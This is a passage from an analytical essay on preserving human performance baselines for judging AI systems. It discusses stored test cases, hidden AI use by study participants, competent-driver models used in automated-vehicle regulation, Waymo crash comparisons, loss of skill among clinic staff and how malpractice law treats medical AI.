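Even in a surprise test, staff who know they are being measured may try harder than they would during a real outage. A test of special cases can also encourage them to practise only those cases. Ordinary cases on randomly chosen days are therefore better for measuring the staff as a whole, but a special test can include enough difficult cases to provide some evidence about an individual.

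### Storing cases and people's answers

An evaluator can compare a future AI with people who worked before it existed by using stored cases that have known outcomes and those people's answers. The British PERFORMS scheme has such cases for mammograms.

A human baseline is much less useful if nobody knows how people produced the answers. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks, mostly tests of AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated how much time people had, and one stated the resolution of their screens. If someone repeats a test in 2031 without knowing the original time limit and gets a lower human score, they will not know whether people have become worse at the task or just had less time.

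*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, lists details that developers should publish, including the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that many of the standard's details appeared in only some of the reports, and a few appeared in none. The standard is for AI developers, but a hospital storing its doctors' answers needs the same details.

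Like published translations, stored cases can leak into an AI's training data and make it look better than it is. An evaluator can check for this by adding new cases of the same kind. If the AI's accuracy drops from 92% on the old cases to 81% on the new ones, while people who have seen neither set score 80% on both, leakage is a likely explanation. If the people's scores also drop, the new cases are probably harder. The best protection is to keep the cases private and leave some unused until an important decision depends on them.

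New cases are necessary anyway, because patients and equipment change. Having the same people answer both old and new cases helps link the two sets. If staff scored 80% on the old set in 2026 and 74% on a new set in 2030, an evaluator could also give the 2030 staff a sample of the old cases. A score of 80% on the sample would suggest that the new set is harder, while 74% would suggest that the staff have become worse.

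### Making sure that unaided people are unaided

By 2023, some people researchers hired to give human answers were already using AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk summarise abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that recognised AI-written text. AI is well suited to summarising, so the share may have been lower for other tasks. But most paid participants, like these workers, have a financial reason to finish quickly.

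Later evidence suggests that telling people not to use AI is not enough. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used it even after a stricter warning.

Hidden AI use can distort a human baseline. Suppose an AI system answers 90% of questions correctly and people alone answer 70%. If 35% of the "unaided" participants copy the AI, the group will score 77%, and the AI's lead will appear to be 13 points instead of 20. An evaluator who knows the share of copiers can correct the score, but that share is usually uncertain. If a third of participants copied, a group score of 77% would imply an unaided score of about 71%, but if 46% copied, it would imply about 66%. The correction also assumes that the copiers would have scored as well as the rest without AI.

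Keystroke records can reveal pasted text, but someone can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it out. For a baseline that has to last for years, it is worth paying people to work in a supervised room, without their phones and on computers without AI. This costs more per participant, so the group will be smaller, but a larger group would not remove the bias from hidden AI use.

### A written model of a competent driver

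Regulators of automated cars sometimes need to know whether a person could have avoided a particular crash. They can't safely test this on people, so they use computer models of drivers. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model responds when another car cuts in.

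One model relies on fixed reaction times:

1. It notices the other car once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.
4. Its braking reaches 7.6 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop, after 0.6 seconds.

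If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver starts braking and by another 9.5 before the two speeds match. The modelled driver will therefore crash if the gap was less than about 21 metres when they noticed the other car, and a regulator who follows the model would call that crash unpreventable. A driver who reacted half a second sooner would need only 16 metres. If an automated car crashed with an initial gap of 18 metres, the regulator would excuse it, though this faster driver would have avoided the crash.

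Olleja and colleagues tested the model on 38 near-crashes from a study that had filmed ordinary American drivers. They removed each driver's braking and let the model respond instead. The model's response typically differed from the driver's by half a second. It braked later than the driver in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked, and crashed in three. All 38 drivers had avoided a crash, which is true of near-crashes by definition. But only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes, so leaving crashes out probably made little difference.

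The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where the other car is heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It never crashed, but it braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 cases, by more than two seconds in five of them. It may therefore classify some crashes as preventable that a competent person could not have prevented. At least for cut-ins, it is probably too strict, while the first model is too lenient.

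Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a more demanding model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. Waymo simulates emergencies caused by other road users, and its software has to do at least as well as this driver across each group of similar emergencies. The software doesn't have to match the driver in every emergency, partly because the driver has an unfair advantage. Waymo tries out braking, swerving left and swerving right, and credits the driver with whichever turns out best.

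Waymo's reference driver is a model of a human driver who never looks away from the road. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real person drives this well. In reconstructions of fatal collisions, the model eliminated 84% of the risk of serious injury when responding to someone else's mistake. This standard will not fall if real drivers become less skilled. But Waymo based the model's reactions on data from real people, so building a similar model for another job requires data from people who still do that job well.

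### The 2026 rules for automated driving

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and manufacturers to keep monitoring its performance after launch.

The rules leave open how to measure such a driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the January draft set no numerical performance requirements. Manufacturers have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported adopting the rules but objected that the human standard "does not define the baseline". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation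 document* summarises a proposed clarification, under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard and no approach would be preferred over others. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working party was still reviewing the guidance in September 2026.

This flexibility is reasonable, given how badly the reaction-time model did in near-crashes. But one manufacturer could compare its car with that model and another could use an always-attentive driver like Waymo's, and both could claim to match a competent human. Regulators can compare these claims only if manufacturers disclose which reference driver they used. They will also need to know whether a manufacturer has changed its reference driver since the last version.

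### Comparing Waymo with actual drivers

Waymo also compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

The human figure comes from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the types of street its taxis use, and gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. It also raises the number of human injury crashes because police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

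Location matters more. The human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing a company's Phoenix taxis with San Francisco drivers would make the taxis look much safer than comparing them with Phoenix drivers. For companies that do not publish their mileage, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, but this method cannot show whether their cars crash less often.

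Waymo (2026) says its comparison is with human drivers in the same areas over the same period. Such a baseline is available as long as enough people drive, but it does not measure unaided driving, because many cars now warn their drivers or brake for them.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and used two human baselines.

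| Waymo compared with | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the latest cars with driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

The two rows imply that drivers of the latest cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. These estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded, and people who buy new cars may also drive differently. The difference between the two groups of drivers hardly affects the conclusion about Waymo. But a system with only 15% fewer property damage claims than drivers in general would be no better than a person in a new car.

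As driver assistance spreads, the average human crash rate should fall, and Waymo's lead could shrink without its cars getting worse. Drivers who rely on assistance might also become less able to drive without it. Crash rates would combine the two effects, so they could fall even while unaided driving got worse. To detect that decline, researchers would need to know which cars had assistance and whether it was on, or to test drivers in a simulator with it switched off.

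### What to record before deployment

Most of these methods work much better if an organisation starts keeping records before its AI system arrives.

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Each person's unaided results, case by case | Following the same people instead of an average that shifts as staff come and go |
| The original images, texts or files, and what eventually happened | Testing any later AI system on the same cases |
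| Why each case arose and how difficult it was | Adjusting for a changed mix of cases, which the Polish researchers could do only partly |
| Time taken, tools, instructions and other working conditions | Repeating the test in the same way |
| Each person's training, experience and earlier use of AI | Distinguishing lost skill from skill that people never had |

After launch, staff also need to log which version of the system they used on each case and whether it was on, a detail that the VA's colonoscopy records lack.

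The records should cover a full year if possible, so that evaluators don't later mistake a seasonal change for a change in skill. They should also include enough cases to detect the smallest decline that would matter.

Staff may reasonably worry that managers will use individual results against them, and those who do have good reason to practise just before a test, avoid difficult cases or quietly use AI. A hospital can reduce this risk by having an outside group hold the individual records and give managers only combined results, except when someone's performance endangers patients.

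Some organisations have already missed the chance to record a pre-AI baseline, because their staff began using chatbots before anyone bought an official system. These organisations can still measure how well their staff work without AI now. The result may reflect some loss of skill, but it will give evaluators in 2031 an earlier figure to compare with their own.

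## Whether the old human standard should still count

Keeping a human baseline costs money, and by 2031 a clinic may have no doctors left who can work as its 2021 staff did. Its manager could fairly ask why anyone should still care how good those doctors were. The case for dropping the comparison has two premises:

1. An evaluation is worth doing only if it helps someone choose between options.
2. The old way of working is no longer an option.

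If both are true, comparing the system with the old way of working is pointless. Supporters can add that losing a skill often doesn't matter. Many people can no longer do long division by hand or find their way across an unfamiliar city with a paper map, and hardly anyone wants to give up calculators or satellite navigation.

The argument is correct for deciding whether to leave a system on next month, because that decision depends only on what today's staff can do without it. But a clinic runs into trouble if it makes only that comparison year after year.

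### A system that justifies its own renewal

Suppose a clinic gets 80 of every 100 cases right with an AI system. Its staff got 85 right before the system arrived, and today's staff would get 70 right without it. Suppose also that nothing else has changed, so staff who had kept practising would still get 85 right. Each time the contract is up, the clinic compares 80 with 70 and renews. Each renewal is justified, but patients are worse off than before the clinic had the system.

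Few clinics would knowingly swap 85 correct cases out of 100 for 80, but they could make that change gradually. Suppose the system alone gets 75 cases right, and the staff correct some of its 25 errors. In the first year the staff are still in practice and correct 13, which brings the total to 88. By the fifth year they correct only five, and the total falls to 80.

| Year | Score with the system | Staff unaided | Benefit seen at renewal | Compared with the old staff |
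|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 85 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | 86 | 81 | +5 | +1 |
| 3 | 84 | 77 | +7 | −1 |
| 4 | 82 | 73 | +9 | −3 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | +10 | −5 |

By renewal, the system's measured benefit has more than tripled, even though the results have got worse. A trial in the first year would have favoured the system by 3 points, but the system's average score over the five years is 84, one point below the old staff's. The clinic should therefore have based its first decision on a forecast of all five years. At renewal, it should keep the system for the time being, because switching it off would lower the score to 70. It should also work out what it would take to get back to 85.

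A manager who expected to leave after two years would have seen an average of 87 and bought the system anyway. *The Capability Transfer* discusses a related problem that Caosun and Aral call the "augmentation trap", in which AI leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes than they would have been without it. The trap arises when the decision-maker has a shorter time horizon than the worker, or when the firm ignores what skill is worth to the worker. It can't be detected from output figures, because AI raises short-run productivity whether or not the worker is in the trap. The result comes from a theoretical model, so it shows that the trap is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

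In the clinic's case, the worry arises only if the system's score falls between what today's staff can score unaided and what practised staff could score. If the old staff had scored 75, the system would beat both them and today's staff. If today's staff could still score 83 unaided, the renewal comparison would already be grounds for switching the system off. And if cases had become so much harder that even practised staff would now score 78, the system would beat them despite scoring below the 85 on file.

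Cost can also change the conclusion. If the savings let the clinic handle 1,100 cases instead of 1,000, it gets 880 right instead of 850. That is an improvement if the extra 100 patients would otherwise have gone without care.

### What it would cost to go back

The accountants who lost their software slowly relearned their work, which counts against the second premise, that the old practice is gone for good. Suppose the clinic switches its system off and its staff improve steadily from 70 to 85 over a year. They average 77.5 that year, 2.5 points below the system's 80. After that they score 5 points above it, so another six months make up for the shortfall.

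With these scores, breaking even always takes one and a half times as long as the retraining. If most of the staff never learned the work and need five years of training, the clinic breaks even after seven and a half years, and by then a better system may outperform them. When the clinic compares the system with the score of 85, it should therefore account for the time and money needed to reach that score. For some clinics, retraining will take too much of either.

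Staff can retrain while the system stays in use. Radiologists, for example, could practise by reading each scan before they see the AI's opinion. But people who never learned the skill need someone to teach them, and teaching them will become much more expensive once the last experienced staff retire.

### Other people's choices

Even a clinic that can't go back to working without the system has information that others need. A hospital that has not yet bought the system has staff who are still in practice, and it can still decide not to buy. If the clinic publishes only its latest benefit of 10 points, measured against staff who are out of practice, the hospital may expect the same gain and end up with a loss of 5.

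The people who approved the system also remain answerable for it. A brief from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). The AMA also wants hospitals and others that require the use of a particular AI product to answer for the harmful errors it causes (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026). To judge whether the product made care worse overall, an investigator needs to know how well doctors would have done without it.

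Blaming the approvers simply because the results turned out badly would be unfair. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English negligence law penalises people for unreasonable choices, and that a choice can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. A manager who relied on a sound trial in 2021 and had no warning of skill loss may have acted reasonably. A manager who buys a similar system today has less excuse for not checking for skill loss, because the Polish results have been published.

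All of this is consistent with the first premise. Evaluations may well exist only to serve choices, but those include the choices of other hospitals and of the next manager who has to approve something.

### When a lost skill is no loss

Mental arithmetic is a good example of a skill people can reasonably let decline. Calculators are far more reliable at sums than people ever were, a spare costs little, and a second calculator can check the first. The World Economic Forum says calculators took a generation to weaken people's mental arithmetic, while AI is reshaping expert work within months. The Forum gives no measurements of the decline in arithmetic, but a faster loss of skill would leave less time to find out whether the skill still mattered.

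Map reading is a slightly weaker example of a skill people can lose without harm, because phones lose power and signal. A driver who gets lost usually wastes a few minutes, but the Boeing 747 pilots who descended below the lowest permitted altitude when they had to navigate without their computer made a more dangerous mistake. Anyone who says that losing a skill doesn't matter has already compared the tool with people who had the skill. That comparison is easy for calculators but still disputed for colonoscopy software.

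Outages can be a weak reason to preserve skill. If the clinic's system is down for 1% of cases, having staff who score 70 unaided instead of 85 lowers the overall score by only 0.15 points. Outages are a much stronger reason where a single failure can kill hundreds of people, or where many hospitals depend on one supplier and would all lose the system at once.

Checking the system's output can matter every day. In the example, the staff went from correcting 13 errors to five, so the loss of skill lowered performance by 8 points while the system was running normally. The Forum argues that people can check a system only if they keep practising the work. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots had error rates of around 55% even though they had the information they needed to catch the mistake. But those studies are evidence that people fail to look, which more practice at flying might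 not fix.

Checking a system's answers also becomes less valuable as the system improves. If a system gets 99 of 100 cases right on its own, a perfect reviewer can correct only one case, and a reviewer who wrongly overrules two correct answers does more harm than good.

### How each generation resets the standard

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there, so a decline over several generations could look small to each of them. The Solutions Journal gives the example of laws that require fish stocks to recover to their level of 20 years earlier, when overfishing had already depleted them.

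A clinic can lose track of its old standard in much less than a generation. A manager who arrives in the third year of the example and leaves after the fifth sees the score fall from 84 to 80. The next manager starts from 80, and neither has seen the staff score 85 on their own.

In a conversation published by the conservation group Oceana, Pauly said that resisting this loss of memory depends on information from the past, which many fisheries scientists dismiss as anecdotal. A clinic with case records from before it adopted an AI system is better placed to judge how its doctors used to perform than one that has to ask its older doctors, because people can remember the past as better than it was. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI even on work they had just finished.

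Pauly's idea explains how people forget an old level, but it doesn't show that the old level was good. A clinic whose staff used to score only 60 has no reason to return to that level.

### Could the law push doctors out?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that American malpractice law could speed up the loss of skill. They consider an AI system that makes significantly fewer diagnostic errors than doctors. A doctor is negligent if their care falls below that of a reasonably competent colleague, and courts raise this standard as technology improves. In a 1932 case, a judge held that sailing a tugboat without a working radio for storm warnings was negligent, although carrying one was not yet the general custom. Courts also came to expect X-rays for fractures soon after the technology arrived.

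If they treat AI the same way, hospitals that don't use it and doctors who overrule it will be in a weak position when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Insurers and hospitals will then see less reason to pay for both the AI and the doctor. As jobs disappear, fewer doctors will train in diagnosis.

Froomkin and colleagues expect the evidence to get worse as well. When a new type of scanner is introduced, experts have to label its images before an AI system can learn from them, and by then there may be few experts left. If AI also chooses the treatment and always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, its decisions will never produce evidence on whether radiation works better. They claim only that nobody could be confident the AI would stay good or keep improving, not that it must get worse.

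They also describe how a legal standard can persist after the evidence for it has weakened. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve deaths and certain disabilities. Later studies undermined those predictions, but patients kept winning malpractice cases, and hospitals came to use the monitors in about 85% of American births. A favourable comparison at launch could create similar legal pressure on doctors to keep using an AI system.

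Froomkin and colleagues call a control group without AI "likely a non-starter" if the AI is better, because its members would get worse care. They see some appeal in taxing medical AI to pay for a reserve corps of expert radiologists, but they prefer changing the legal standard to require both AI and a meaningful review by a doctor. They concede that this would be expensive and that some patients might not be able to afford care. The change would keep doctors in work, but a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis is not working unaided, so preserving a human baseline would also require doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

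A short reply on the website of Equitable Growth, an American think tank, objects that doctors cannot leave the process because they later judge whether a diagnosis was correct. This is true of many diagnoses, but those doctors also need a way to gain the skill to judge them.

Berz disputes the first step, at least for English law, arguing that better average accuracy would not by itself oblige a doctor to use AI. The system would also need regulatory approval, endorsement from a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England), and enough transparency for doctors to judge when to trust it. Once those conditions were met, a doctor who did not use it would have to explain why. Berz also points out that a system that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in question. That is a good defence for a doctor with a record of unaided results, but fewer doctors will be able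 to use it as skills fade.

Recent evidence somewhat supports the fear that doctors will hesitate to overrule AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a study in which mock jurors considered radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, more than when AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate. A real jury would also benefit from knowing how often competent radiologists miss such cases without AI.

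Mock jurors do not set legal precedents, and experts told Bettelheim that few exist in this area. An Alabama case over a patient's death involved software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts rule the same way, doctors could be sued both for trusting AI and for overruling it.

### Setting a fixed standard instead

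A fixed standard would have caught the clinic's decline. If a regulator had required a score of 83 from the start, the clinic would have failed in the fourth year, no matter how badly its staff would have done alone. Patients have good reason to prefer this rule, because someone with a tumour needs the clinic to find it, whether or not a doctor in 2021 would have. The rule also prevents a clinic from using its weak staff to justify buying a weak system.

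But someone has to choose the figure of 83. If the regulator requires only 75, the clinic will pass every year while doing worse than its old staff did. If it requires 95, every clinic may fail, and the regulator will have to close them all or ignore its own rule. To choose sensibly, the regulator needs to know what level clinics can reach at a reasonable cost. A regulator who had seen only today's scores of 70 and 80 might consider 80 ambitious, just as lawmakers mistook depleted fish stocks for healthy ones.

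The old human results are valuable here because they prove that a score of 85 was once possible. A system that scored 90 at a similar clinic would be better proof. If patients change, the regulator will have to check whether 85 is still achievable, for instance by testing people who have stayed in practice.

Failing the standard also does not determine what the clinic should do next. Switching the system off would lower the clinic's score from 80 to 70. A regulator could instead let the clinic keep the system and set a deadline for reaching 83, either by retraining staff or by buying a better system.
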